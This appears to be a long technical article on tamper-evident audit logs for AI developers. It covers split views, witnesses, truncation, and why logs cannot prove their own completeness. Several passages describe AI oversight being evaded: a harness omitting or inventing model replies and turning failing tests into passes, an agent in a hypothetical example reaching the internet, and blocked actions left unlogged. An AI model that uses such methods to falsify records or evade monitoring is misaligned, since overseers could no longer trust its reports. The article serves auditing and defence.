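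The journal, the logging system installed by default on almost all modern Linux distributions, offers sealing of this kind with a default interval of 15 minutes. If the intervals start on the quarter-hour, an agent that took over the machine at 14:20 would find the key for 14:15 to 14:30 and could alter anything written since 14:15 without detection. To do the same to earlier records, it would need keys that no longer exist on the machine.

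This protects an honest developer from intruders, but it doesn't protect an auditor from a developer who copies each key before destroying it. Crosby and Wallach write that such schemes assume the logger is honest until it fails. The starting key also creates a problem in a dispute, because anyone who can use it to check the journal's seals can also forge them. An auditor who reports a broken seal therefore can't prove to a court that they didn't break it themselves. A signed checkpoint avoids this problem because the key that checks a signature can't create one.

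### The journal's sealing in practice

In a 2023 paper, *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reported three weaknesses in the journal's sealing. One let an intruder forge entries for any past time. Another let an intruder cut entries off the end of a sealed log and resume logging. The third affected which entries appeared when an administrator filtered the log. In each case the journal's checking tool reported no problem. The underlying cryptography was sound, but the tool didn't check everything the cryptography allowed it to check.

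The researchers reported their findings in January 2023 to the maintainers of systemd, the software suite that includes the journal. In March the maintainers replied that none of the findings was a security vulnerability, and a few days later they stopped answering. That reply is hard to reconcile with the journal's manual, which describes sealing as protection against "unnoticed alteration". In August the researchers submitted fixes, and the maintainers accepted two, for the forgery and the truncation. Both appeared in systemd version 255 in December 2023.

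A later version of the analysis, *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, adds that all three weaknesses had existed since systemd introduced sealing in 2012, and that the accepted fix leaves one narrow case of truncation undetected. The disagreement has never been settled. The truncation weakness's entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, was still labeled "disputed" after an update in October 2026 (*CVE-2023-31438*, 2023).

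Truncation, the removal of records from the end of a log, is easy to overlook because the remaining records are genuine. It can also remove the traces of a recent intrusion, since those are at the end of the log. A checkpoint held outside the company immediately reveals the truncation because it gives the log's earlier length. The journal's weaknesses went unreported for eleven years, which is also a reason for auditors to write or commission their own checking program instead of running the developer's.

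### A log that learned to truncate

Hypercore is an append-only log in which one writer holds the signing key and any number of readers can copy the records from the writer or from one another. Its designers have changed their minds about truncation. *DEP-0002* (Frazee and Buus, 2018) specified Hypercore for Dat, a system for sharing datasets, partly to prevent authors from altering a dataset's history after publishing it. The writer signs the top hash of a Merkle tree of the records after each addition. If a reader's program receives a signed update that conflicts with a tree it has already verified, it treats the log as corrupt and stops copying.

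That rule also applies to honest mistakes. Frazee and Buus warn that someone who uses the same key on two devices can easily create two different records with the same number, and the log then fails to replicate. Restoring a backup can cause the same failure. If the example developer lost its disk, restored the six records of 17 November and added a new record 6, readers who already had the old record 6 would reject everything that followed.

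npm's *Hypercore*, the package page for version 10, lists support for truncation among the new features. The writer can now shorten the log to any earlier length and continue from there. To soften record 3, the developer could cut the log back to three records, add the new version and then add records 4 to 7 again. The log would once more hold eight records.

Readers can learn of this from the log's fork number, which starts at 0 and by default rises by one at each truncation. According to Pears' current documentation, *Hypercore*, the writer's signature covers this number as well as the log's length and top hash. When a truncation reaches a reader, the software raises an event that the reader's program can respond to, for example by alerting the auditor. But the software accepts the new history by default, so a program that ignores the event continues with the softened report.

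An auditor who first opens the log in December gets no such event. From a fork number of 1, the auditor could tell that the developer had truncated the log, but not what it had removed. A fork number of 0 would be weak evidence that the log was intact, because a developer willing to modify its own software could sign any number for a reader who has no earlier copy. Here too, the auditor can reliably detect a change only with something saved before it. With Hypercore, that means keeping each signed top hash, length and fork number, and turning off the setting that accepts forks.

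Current versions also offer a way to avoid accidental forks. After the software repairs a database that may have lost recent records, it marks the log as recovering. If the writer has named trusted readers, additions then wait until those readers have had nothing newer for eight seconds. In the backup example, if the software marked the restored log as recovering, the developer's machine could get records 6 and 7 back from the regulator before writing anything new. With this safeguard, an honest developer would seldom need to truncate an audit log, and an auditor could reasonably ask for an explanation and the removed records whenever the fork number rises.

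## Can a developer show different auditors different histories?

A developer can show different auditors different histories, and every check that one auditor makes alone will still succeed. Suppose the developer keeps two versions of the example log and shows the true one to the auditor and the other to the regulator. In the regulator's version, a note about routine maintenance replaces the incident report in record 3.

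| | Auditor's copy | Regulator's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 | Incident report: a model under test reached the public internet | Routine maintenance of the test environment |
| Records 0–2 and 4–7 | As in the example | The same |
| Length in the checkpoint | 8 | 8 |
| Top hash in the checkpoint | T₈ | T₈′ |
| Developer's signature | Valid | Valid |

A developer who shows different readers different histories of the same log creates a split view, also called equivocation or a fork. If the developer wants to hide record 3 from one reader, replacing it works better than leaving it out, because both copies keep the same length and numbering.

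If the regulator asks for record 3, the developer sends the maintenance note with h(2), h(0–1) and h(4–7). It would send the auditor the same three hashes, since none of them depends on record 3. The regulator hashes the note, combines the result with the three hashes, and gets T₈′, the top hash in its own checkpoint. Consistency proofs show that a newer checkpoint only adds records to an older one. They also succeed if the developer has kept the versions separate since record 3, because the regulator's earlier checkpoints then come from the same altered version as its latest one.

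### What a signature leaves open

The developer's signature on T₈ proves that the developer signed it, but not that the developer signed nothing else for the same eight positions.

*You can lie but not deny* (Hu and Toueg, 2025) separates two things a dishonest writer can do. The writer can publish a value, wait until one reader has seen it, then erase it and deny having written it. A signature prevents this, because the reader can show the signed value to everyone else. The writer can also sign several different values where the rules allow only one, and signatures alone don't prevent that.

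Hu and Toueg work with registers, a standard model of shared storage in distributed computing theory. A register holds a value that one participant can write and all can read. An append-only log fits the model if the value is the whole list of records. Hu and Toueg define a "sticky" register, which never changes after its first write, to stop a writer from signing several values. Once an honest reader reads a value from it, every honest reader who reads it later gets the same value.

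They show how to build sticky registers from ordinary ones without signatures if *n* > 3*f*, where *n* is the number of participants and *f* is the number who may be dishonest. They also prove that this is impossible if 3 ≤ *n* ≤ 3*f*. A developer, an auditor and a regulator therefore can't build sticky registers this way if one of the three may be dishonest. With signatures, existing methods for some related tasks need only *n* > 2*f*, so three participants are enough in that case.

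### Definitions that allow any answer

Some standard definitions of a correct register don't rule out split views. A register is linearizable if all reads and writes fit a single order, consistent with their timing, in which each read returns the latest value written. When the writer may be dishonest, the usual definition applies only to what honest participants observed, and we may add any writes by the dishonest writer to complete the order.

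Suppose the auditor reads the log at 10:00 and finds the incident report, the regulator reads it at 10:05 and finds the maintenance note, and the auditor reads it again at 10:10 and finds the report. These reads satisfy the definition if we assume the developer rewrote the log just before each one. Under the same assumption, any other values would satisfy it too. Kshemkalyani, Piduguralla and colleagues (2024), in *Construction of a Byzantine Linearizable SWMR Atomic Register from SWSR Atomic Registers*, object that such a register counts as correct "no matter what values the correct readers return".

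View consistency is an added requirement that honest readers can't get conflicting values for the same write. In one construction that meets it, the writer has a separate channel to each reader, and a value counts only after it has reached more than two-thirds of the readers. The construction uses signatures and works if fewer than a third of the readers are dishonest, even when the writer is dishonest too. A vendor's claim of "linearizable" storage doesn't protect auditors from a dishonest developer, so they need to ask whether two readers could receive different records for the same position.

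### Keeping two histories apart

A split view becomes harder to maintain as the log grows. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) studies this in a file system that stores shared files on a server its users don't trust. In the simplest version of the design, each user signs every operation together with the complete history before it. Before each new operation, the user's program checks that the history from the server includes that user's own last operation.

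Suppose Alice changes a file and the server hides the change from Bob, who then reads the old version. Bob signs a history without Alice's change, while Alice has signed one that includes it, so neither history extends the other. If the server later shows Bob anything new from Alice, her signature will cover a history that conflicts with his, and his program will detect the attack. To avoid detection, the server must permanently hide each user's new operations from the other. This property is called fork consistency, and Cachin, shelat and Shraer credit Mazières and Shasha with introducing it in 2002.

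Li and colleagues say that fork consistency is the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online. They also suggest limiting how long a split can go unnoticed by having a trusted machine update one file every five seconds. Users who see the latest update know that the server can have separated them only within the last five seconds.

The developer in the example faces the same burden. On 29 November it has to add record 8 to both versions and send each reader the right checkpoint. If a program sends the regulator the auditor's nine-record checkpoint by mistake, the developer can't produce a valid consistency proof from T₈′ to that checkpoint. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that a dishonest server may also be caught if a reader connects through a proxy and the server doesn't recognise the reader.

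But Alice and Bob write to the file system, so their signed operations carry evidence of what each has seen. Auditors only read the developer's log, so they leave no such evidence in it. If two auditors never talk to each other, a careful developer could show them different histories for years.

### Comparing checkpoints

The simplest remedy is for the auditors to compare their checkpoints. If two checkpoints cover the same number of records, their top hashes must match. If one covers six records and the other eight, the auditors ask the developer for a consistency proof between them. An auditor with a full copy of the log can instead compute the top hash of the first six records and compare it with the shorter checkpoint.

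In the example, the auditor and the regulator would find that the developer had signed both T₈ and T₈′ for a log of eight records. Anyone with the developer's public key can verify this evidence without seeing any of the records.

*On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Environments* (Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein, 2021) notes that detecting equivocation requires either a global view or both conflicting messages. Each message looks valid by itself. Auditors therefore have to exchange checkpoints over a channel the developer doesn't control, such as direct email or a shared page.

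An access agreement that bars auditors from exchanging checkpoints removes their simplest protection against a split view. Confidentiality is a weak reason for such a ban, since a checkpoint contains hashes and no readable records. Mih notes that a checkpoint does reveal the log's length and how often the developer issues checkpoints. If the number of records is sensitive, the developer can add dummy records.

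### Witnesses

Comparing checkpoints after the fact works only if auditors remember to do it. Witnesses make the comparison a condition of accepting a checkpoint. A witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if the checkpoint extends the last one the witness signed. The developer sends the witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof, signs the checkpoint and stores it, without needing to see the records.

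A witness has to check each new checkpoint against the last one it recorded itself. Mih warns that a developer with two versions of the log can supply a valid consistency proof within each one. If a witness accepts whatever "previous checkpoint" the developer names, it will sign both versions. A service that only dates each checkpoint doesn't prevent a split view, and a witness run by the developer counts only as another copy of the log.

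If every auditor requires a signature from the same honest witness, the developer can't maintain a split view between them. After signing T₈, the witness will refuse to sign T₈′. But relying on one witness is risky because it might be offline or under the developer's influence. A log can instead use *n* witnesses and have readers accept any checkpoint with valid signatures from at least *k* of them.

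Suppose the developer obtains *k* signatures for T₈ from a set of witnesses A, and *k* for T₈′ from a set B. Both sets come from the same *n* witnesses, so together they contain at most *n*. The number that belong to both is

|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B| ≥ *k* + *k* − *n* = 2*k* − *n*

Every witness in both sets has signed two conflicting histories, which an honest witness never does. A split view therefore needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses.

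With *n* = 5 witnesses and *k* = 3 required signatures, the minimum number of dishonest witnesses is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. Witnesses 1, 2 and 3 could sign the auditor's version and witnesses 3, 4 and 5 the regulator's, so only witness 3 would have to sign both. With *k* = 4, the minimum is 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. Witnesses 1 to 4 could sign one version and witnesses 2 to 5 the other, so witnesses 2, 3 and 4 would have to sign both.

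The higher threshold makes the log easier to interrupt. With *k* = 3, the developer can get a checkpoint accepted while two of the five witnesses are offline, but with *k* = 4, no more than one can be offline. An auditor who mainly fears collusion should still prefer *k* = 4, because they would notice a delay but not a split view.

A witness counts as dishonest here if someone has stolen its key, or if it restores an old backup and loses its record of what it signed. Several devices should count as one witness if a single operator could make them all sign.

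If *k* is half of *n* or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the developer can show different readers different histories without any dishonest witness. Readers who set different thresholds can have the same problem. The Hacker News commenter agwa gives the example of a log whose users accept 3 signatures out of 10. Anyone monitoring that log needs at least 8 signatures, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. With only 7, the two groups of witnesses might not overlap.

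*Mémoire partagée fiable dans les systèmes asynchones avec processus Byzantins* (Mostéfaoui, Petrolia and colleagues, 2015) uses the same overlap to build shared registers without signatures. Among *n* participants, any two groups of *n* − *t* share at least *n* − 2*t* members. When *n* > 3*t*, that is more than *t*, so if at most *t* participants are dishonest, at least one honest participant is in both groups.

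### Publishing checkpoints in a public ledger

A developer can also publish each checkpoint where everyone sees the same version. This could be a newspaper notice, as Crosby and Wallach mention, or a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under common rules.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested the method on records of AI agents' actions. Their program groups the records into batches and publishes one 32-byte hash for each batch. Each hash also depends on the previous batch's hash. They created forks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain or a Merkle tree alone detected none of them, since each branch was valid by itself. Comparison with the published hashes exposed all ten. That result follows from the design, but it shows that adding more hashes inside the developer's log doesn't help detect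 forks.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 1,000 hashes, enough for 100,000 events in batches of 100, would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees and the exchange rate. Under the same assumptions, a developer publishing one checkpoint a week would pay about $358 a year on Ethereum, or 12 cents on the cheaper network.

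Readers still have to check the same ledger account. If the developer directs the auditor to one account and the regulator to another, it can publish a different history in each. The proposal therefore requires a known account for each log. If the developer publishes two hashes for the same batch there, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public ledger is mainly useful in disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary. They acknowledge that a transparency log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the auditors are known in advance. An AI developer with a few appointed auditors is usually in that position.

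### Hardware that signs once per position

The remedies so far detect a split view or have other people refuse to sign one. Special hardware can stop the developer from producing one. In 2007, Chun, Maniatis and others proposed such a design, called attested append-only memory. A trusted component keeps the signing key and signs only one entry for each position in a log. Once the component has signed the incident report as record 3, the developer can't get a valid signature for the maintenance note in the same position. Jacob and colleagues describe other designs, which use a hardware counter that can only go up.

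This also makes it easier for computers to agree. PBFT is a protocol that a group of computers uses to agree on the order of requests. Zhang reports that adding attested append-only memory let PBFT tolerate dishonesty in up to half of the group instead of a third, and reduced performance by about 4%.

For an AI developer's log, the component would probably sit in the developer's own building. Auditors would have to trust its manufacturer and its resistance to physical attack. They would also have to agree on one component's key, because a developer with two components could keep a separate history on each.

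### How website certificates handle the problem

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, has dealt with the risk of split views at a much larger scale. Each log that receives a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and the website sends these timestamps to browsers with the certificate. Browsers often require timestamps from two or more logs, so more than one log would have to misbehave to hide a certificate from monitors, the people who search the logs for suspicious certificates.

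The plan for detecting split views was gossip, in which people and programs that use a log would exchange the signed checkpoints they receive. The IETF, the body that publishes Internet standards, has since closed the working group behind Certificate Transparency. Newer designs compare checkpoints before readers accept them. Sigsum, a project that builds transparent logs for digital signatures, describes its use of witnesses as gossip built into the log.

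*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned successor that is closer to an AI developer's situation, because the party that creates the records also runs the log. Each certificate authority logs everything it issues, and only it can write to that log. It sends new checkpoints to outside "cosigners", which check that the log has only grown. Some cosigners also keep a full copy. The certificate contains an inclusion proof and the cosigners' signatures, and browsers choose which cosigners to trust.

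Browsers reject certificates without the required signatures, but nobody automatically rejects an AI model because its developer's log checkpoints lack witness signatures. Auditors would have to get a requirement for witness signatures into a contract or a law.

The successor is still being tested. Chrome planned to accept applications for test cosigners from July 2026, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026). Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the first public certificates of this kind are due in the first quarter of 2027 and Chrome's new list of trusted authorities in the third.

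General-purpose witnesses are at a similar stage. In April 2026, Google offered development and staging witnesses but was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists testing and staging witnesses. Geomys, a software company, warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that its alarms don't page anyone.

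transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built devices in the hands of trusted custodians. One team at Google operates that network, and the article itself calls for more independent operators. An AI developer that wanted five independent witnesses in 2026 would therefore have done better to recruit them directly. Its auditors are obvious candidates, since a witness needs only a small program and enough storage to remember its last checkpoint.

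### What a date in the log proves

The developer dates each record and can choose any date. A checkpoint held outside the company limits how late a record could have been written. If the auditor received the six-record checkpoint on 17 November, record 3 existed by that day. The developer could still have written it on 16 November and dated it 12 November.

Mih calculates how far a developer could backdate a record by adding the longest interval between checkpoints to the time a witness takes to respond. With weekly checkpoints and a witness that responds within an hour, a developer could backdate a record by up to seven days and an hour without contradicting any checkpoint. Daily checkpoints would cut this to 25 hours.

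An earlier checkpoint limits how early the developer could have added a record. If the auditor also holds a checkpoint from 9 November that covers three records, the developer must have added record 3 to the log between the two checkpoints, though it could have drafted the text earlier. To prove that a record is no older than a certain day, the developer can include in it something nobody could have predicted before that day, such as a witness's latest signature.

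These limits apply to the record, not to the event it describes. The log would look the same if the model in record 3 had reached the internet in October and the developer had waited weeks to report it. To date the event, the auditor needs other evidence, such as connection records from the network provider.

### Old checkpoints and missing records

A developer can hide an incident for a while without creating a split view. Suppose that on 23 November it gives the regulator the six-record checkpoint of 17 November and says nothing has happened since. The checkpoint is genuine and consistent with the auditor's eight-record one, but the regulator doesn't learn of the incident in record 6. Design notes from Sigsum (2021) describe this attack on a monitor that gets its checkpoints only from an untrusted party. Witnesses prevent the attacker from forking the log, but the attacker can still delay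 detection by supplying old checkpoints.

The regulator therefore needs to check a checkpoint's age as well as its signatures. Witnesses can add the time to their signatures, which gives the regulator a source of time that the developer doesn't control. The developer also has to issue checkpoints on schedule when it has no new records. It can do this under Mih's rules because a new checkpoint may have the same length as the last. If a daily checkpoint doesn't arrive, the regulator can ask the witnesses for their latest copy.

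A current checkpoint doesn't guarantee access to the records it covers. If the regulator has six records and a fresh checkpoint for eight, it knows that two are missing but can't work out their contents from the hashes. The witnesses never had the records, so they can't supply them either. Unless another party holds a full copy, the regulator has to get records 6 and 7 from the developer.

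## Can an auditor tell that something was never recorded?

An auditor can't tell from the log that something was never recorded. Suppose two developers each own 1,000 chips and keep the eight records of the example log. The first did exactly what its records describe. The second did the same, but also rented 500 chips, trained a fourth model on them and recorded none of it. Both send out checkpoints at the same times, so an auditor receives the same data from each, apart from the developers' names and signing keys.

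The auditor can run any test on the two logs, such as checking the signatures, requesting proofs, comparing checkpoints with other auditors or asking an AI model to look for suspicious patterns. The result depends only on the log and perhaps on some random numbers unrelated to the developer. Since the two logs are the same, the test is as likely to flag the honest developer as the dishonest one.

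*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves a version of this argument. In the paper, an auditor can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the same records could exist whether the claim is true or false, an auditor who never gives a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change that verdict. Contradicting a claim of completeness is much easier than supporting one. A single proven training run missing from the log contradicts the claim that the log contains every run. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any unlogged run.

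The argument assumes that the dishonest developer keeps its log consistent. If the developer left out run C but still counted its chip-hours, the weekly total would exceed the sum for the logged runs. More detailed records make omissions harder, because the developer has to leave out or alter every record connected with the missing event. But they can't rule out omissions, because the rented chips need not affect any figure in the log.

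Consecutive numbers and hashes protect only the records that a checkpoint outside the company already covers. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* also proposes an end-of-sequence marker, which lets a reader notice that the last record is missing, but only if that record had a place in the sequence.

Designers of logging systems often acknowledge the limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Nakrani assumes that the program records events honestly. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes software that filters what an AI assistant sees when a user shares a screen. The software's hash-chain check accepts an empty log because a log without records has no broken links.

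In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness falsifies its own log. A harness is a program that runs an AI agent by passing messages between a model and its tools, and it usually also records the run. The researchers altered one harness so that in 14 runs it left a reply from the model out of its record, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's own hash chain passed verification on all 28 runs.

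Careful reading didn't reliably expose the omissions either. Dai and colleagues used two AI models to judge whether each record was faithful. One labeled 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other labeled 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones.

### Four ways a record can fail

| Failure | Example | Evidence in the log | Evidence elsewhere |
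|---|---|---|---|
| Never captured | A training run on 500 rented chips | None | The rental company's invoice |
| Recorded late | The model in record 3 reached the internet on 20 October, and the developer logged it on 12 November | A gap of 23 days, if the record gives the true date of the event | The network provider's connection records |
| Captured in part | Record 6 doesn't mention that the agent copied the database | An empty field, if the log's format has a field for copied data | The database's own access records |
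| Recorded falsely | Record 4 gives 134,400 chip-hours when the true figure is 151,200 | A signed figure, which may conflict with other records | An electricity bill |

When nobody records an event, an auditor has nothing to ask about. Even a late, partial or false record would identify the event and commit the developer to an account of it.

Omissions can be accidental. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call (a request to use a tool) per reply. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this or one other problem, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, yet those records looked complete and orderly.

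That failure counts as partial capture if one record covers a whole run, and as missing records if each reply should have its own record. A developer and its auditors must therefore agree on what one record covers before they can count missing records.

A gap in the records doesn't prove that a rule was broken. In a worked example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a firm requires a person to approve every external email that its AI agent sends with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows no approval, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour while moving data between storage systems. Somebody may have approved the email, so the correct verdict is "undecidable". The auditor should report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping.

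### The "completeness invariant"

Some designers claim that a log can show its own completeness. After xAI's image generator, Grok, produced large numbers of harmful images in January 2026, outsiders couldn't check how many requests it had refused. VeritasChain Standards Organization (2026), in *The Accountability Gap*, proposed that an AI system log every request before checking whether it is safe, and afterwards log exactly one outcome. The totals must then satisfy a "completeness invariant", a rule that should hold at all times:

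attempts = generations + refusals + errors

The post gives an example with 145,000 attempts, made up of 140,000 generations, 4,500 refusals and 500 errors. It claims that the rule "makes selective logging mathematically impossible".

This claim is wrong, though the rule does catch one kind of omission. If the developer logs a request, generates a harmful image and leaves out the outcome, the log has one more attempt than outcomes. But if another 10,000 requests reach the model through an internal tool without logging, both sides of the equation stay at 145,000. The developer could also leave out both an attempt and its generation, and both sides would fall to 144,999.

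The same organisation has since narrowed its claim. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft proposal for an Internet standard, acknowledges that the rule can't reveal requests that were never logged, and that the totals still balance if an attempt and its outcome are both removed. The October version no longer says that logging requests first "prevents" selective logging. It says only that an attempt without an outcome is visible if somebody has registered the attempt with an outside log.

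How soon the developer registers attempts therefore matters a lot. Kamimura's basic arrangement allows daily registration, which would give a developer up to a day to see how attempts turned out and drop the embarrassing ones along with their outcomes. The strictest arrangement requires registration within seconds. Even then, the developer could read a request before deciding whether to log it, and no outsider could tell.

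Zhang also lists completeness among the guarantees of a program that records AI agents' actions, but it covers only actions that pass the program's permission and budget checks. In a test with 20 actions, the program logged the 15 it permitted and blocked the other five, which broke the agent's limits, without logging them. An auditor may care most about blocked actions. If an agent tried ten times to open a database outside its task and succeeded on the eleventh, the log would show only the successful attempt. Zhang left out blocked actions deliberately and notes that an operator could choose to log them.

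### Making the log a condition of use

Browsers can enforce the logging of website certificates because a certificate is useful only if browsers accept it, and the certificate authority doesn't control the browsers.

For a training run on rented chips, the cloud provider could act as the browser does and refuse to start a job until the developer supplies an inclusion proof for the record of the job's start. To keep the fourth model secret, the developer in the example would have to find a provider that didn't require this proof. On its own 1,000 chips, the developer also controls the software that starts jobs, so the check would need hardware or staff that the developer can't override.

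Customers could impose the condition later. A government buyer, for example, could refuse any model whose developer can't show a record of the run that produced it. The record would have to include a hash of the finished model; otherwise the developer could present the record of a different run. The condition would cover only models the developer sells. If the developer used the fourth model only for its own research, no customer would ask for the record.

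An incident is harder to cover than a certificate, because it doesn't need anyone's acceptance. A developer doesn't want an incident the way a website owner wants a working certificate, so recording has to be a condition of something the developer does want. For instance, a mail gateway could hold an AI agent's message until it has recorded it. The record would exist whether or not anyone later called the message an incident, and an auditor could search the messages for incidents. But the gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it, and the model in record 3 reached the internet through a connection that nobody knew about.

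An insurer could also refuse to pay for damage from any incident that the developer failed to log within, say, three days. That would encourage the developer to log incidents costly enough to lead to a claim, but it wouldn't encourage them to log near misses.

### Automatic capture

If a platform writes the records, the developer's staff can't forget to write them or decide against it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training platform that works this way. A user uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record of the job. In tests, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

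The main drawback is that users can't run their own code on the platform, because such code could bypass or falsify the recording. The prototype trains only models for classification and regression (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers), using one software library, TensorFlow. A leading AI developer that writes its own training software couldn't work under these limits. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure hardware might later allow a wider range of code.

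The records also depend on whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues treat the platform as a neutral third party and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. If the developer ran it, the developer would still be the only writer. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the platform's software could let a job run without a record. Even a flawless platform would record only the jobs submitted to it, so the developer could keep the fourth model out of the records by training it elsewhere.

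Zhang's design places the recording in a separate program, called a kernel, that AI agents can't alter. Agents run commands themselves and then report the results to the kernel, which checks each report's format but not its truth. An agent that ran a command and never reported it would leave no record, unless something else forced it to go through the kernel. An AI developer's own engineers could also stop the kernel or alter its records, because they would normally have full administrator rights.

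Automatic capture therefore works only if the event can't bypass the capture point and someone other than the developer controls that point. Few existing systems come close to meeting both conditions. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents, and in every one, only the harness wrote the record.

### Signed statements that nothing happened

A developer can also log regular statements that certain events didn't happen. On 29 November, along with the weekly total, it might add: "From 23 to 29 November, no training run except A, B and C used more than ten chips, owned or rented." Someone in a position to know would sign it.

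Without such a statement, a log with no entry for the rented chips is ambiguous. The developer may have rented none, or someone may have forgotten to record them or assumed that the log covered only the company's own chips. With the statement, the same omission becomes a signed, dated false claim. The auditor still can't detect the lie from the log, but if a rental invoice turns up in 2028, the auditor can prove it by comparing the invoice with the statement. The auditor will also notice if a weekly statement doesn't arrive, perhaps because an employee refused to sign it.

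Financial auditors have long used statements of this kind. Under an archived standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US public companies, a company's management confirms in writing, among other things, that there are no unrecorded transactions or undisclosed side agreements. The PCAOB describes these statements as a complement to other audit procedures, so an auditor would still look for unrecorded transactions.

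The usefulness of a signed statement depends on its wording and the penalty for signing a false one. If it reads "No incidents occurred", the developer can decide what counts as an incident. Someone who doesn't know about the rented chips could also sign a false statement in good faith. A better statement would define its terms and list what the signer checked, such as every chip cluster and every cloud invoice for the week. The auditor could then request the same invoices.

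### Matching the log against an independent record

To find an omission, an auditor has to start with evidence from outside the log. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can pick shipping documents and check that each has a matching sale in the accounts. Checking recorded sales against shipping documents can expose invented sales but not missing ones.

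An auditor of an AI developer could start from cloud invoices, staff interviews or, for compute use, network taps and power sensors, then check whether the log has a record of each event found there. Requesting randomly chosen old records from the log can't replace this check, because it reveals only whether records that were once in the log have been lost.

Dai and colleagues tried matching on AI agents. They kept a second record outside the harness, covering every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. Comparing the two records in both directions exposed all 28 false records that had passed the harness's own hash-chain check. In a later test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it found real gaps that SWE-agent had left in 15 of those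 84.

These results hold only if the harness cannot alter the second record or reach the model by another route, and if whoever keeps the second record is honest. Dai and colleagues could check their second record because the model's provider had stored its own copy of every call, and all 708 calls matched. An AI developer that runs its own models would both keep the second record and provide the model, so an auditor might find no copy held by anyone else.

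A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. In another case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which happened without another record, such as one that identifies the program that sent the email.

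### How many events must an auditor find?

Suppose the developer has left a share *f* of all events out of the log, and the auditor finds *m* events in an independent source. If each find is independent of the others and of whether the developer logged the event, any one of them is in the log with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that all *m* are in the log is (1 − *f*)^*m*. The chance of finding at least one omission is therefore

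P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)^*m* must be no more than 0.05, so

*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

If the developer has omitted 5% of events, this gives 2.9957 / 0.0513, or about 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 events. If the developer has omitted 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995. When *f* is small, the number of events needed is close to 3 divided by *f*.

| Share omitted | Events needed for a 95% chance |
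|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the log contains all 59 sampled events, the auditor can say that an omission rate of 5% or more would probably have produced at least one missing event in the sample. The result doesn't prove that the log is complete, and it is weak evidence against a much lower rate. If the developer had omitted only 0.1% of events, a sample of 59 would have had about a 6% chance of including an omitted event.

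The formula is also accurate only if the number of events is large compared with the sample. If there were only 1,000 events and the developer had hidden one, the auditor would need to check 950 different events for a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore better suited to detecting habitual omissions than to finding a single serious incident that the developer has hidden.

### Shared blind spots

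The formula fails if the auditor's source tends to miss the same events as the log. Suppose the developer logs every job on its own chips and none on rented chips, and the auditor draws the sample from the job scheduler in the developer's own data centre. Every sampled job will be in the log, however large the sample is.

The test is also weaker if the auditor's source misses some of the same jobs as the log. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 jobs and left 500 (5%) out of the log, and 450 of those ran on rented chips that the source doesn't cover. The source covers the other 9,550 jobs, of which only 50, or about 0.5%, are missing from the log. A sample of 59 then has about a 27% chance of exposing an omission instead of 95%, and the auditor would need to sample about 571 jobs to get back to 95%.

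Dai and colleagues deliberately produced such a blind spot. In 14 runs, they changed any failing software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. The false result also entered the part of the second record that covered messages to and from the model. But another part of that record had separately logged the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which here showed whether the test had passed. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and there were no false alarms in 14 control runs.

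Auditors have a better chance of finding an omission if they choose a source where omissions are likely to be common. If one job in five on rented chips is missing from the log, an auditor who checks 14 jobs picked at random from the rental companies' records has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing job.

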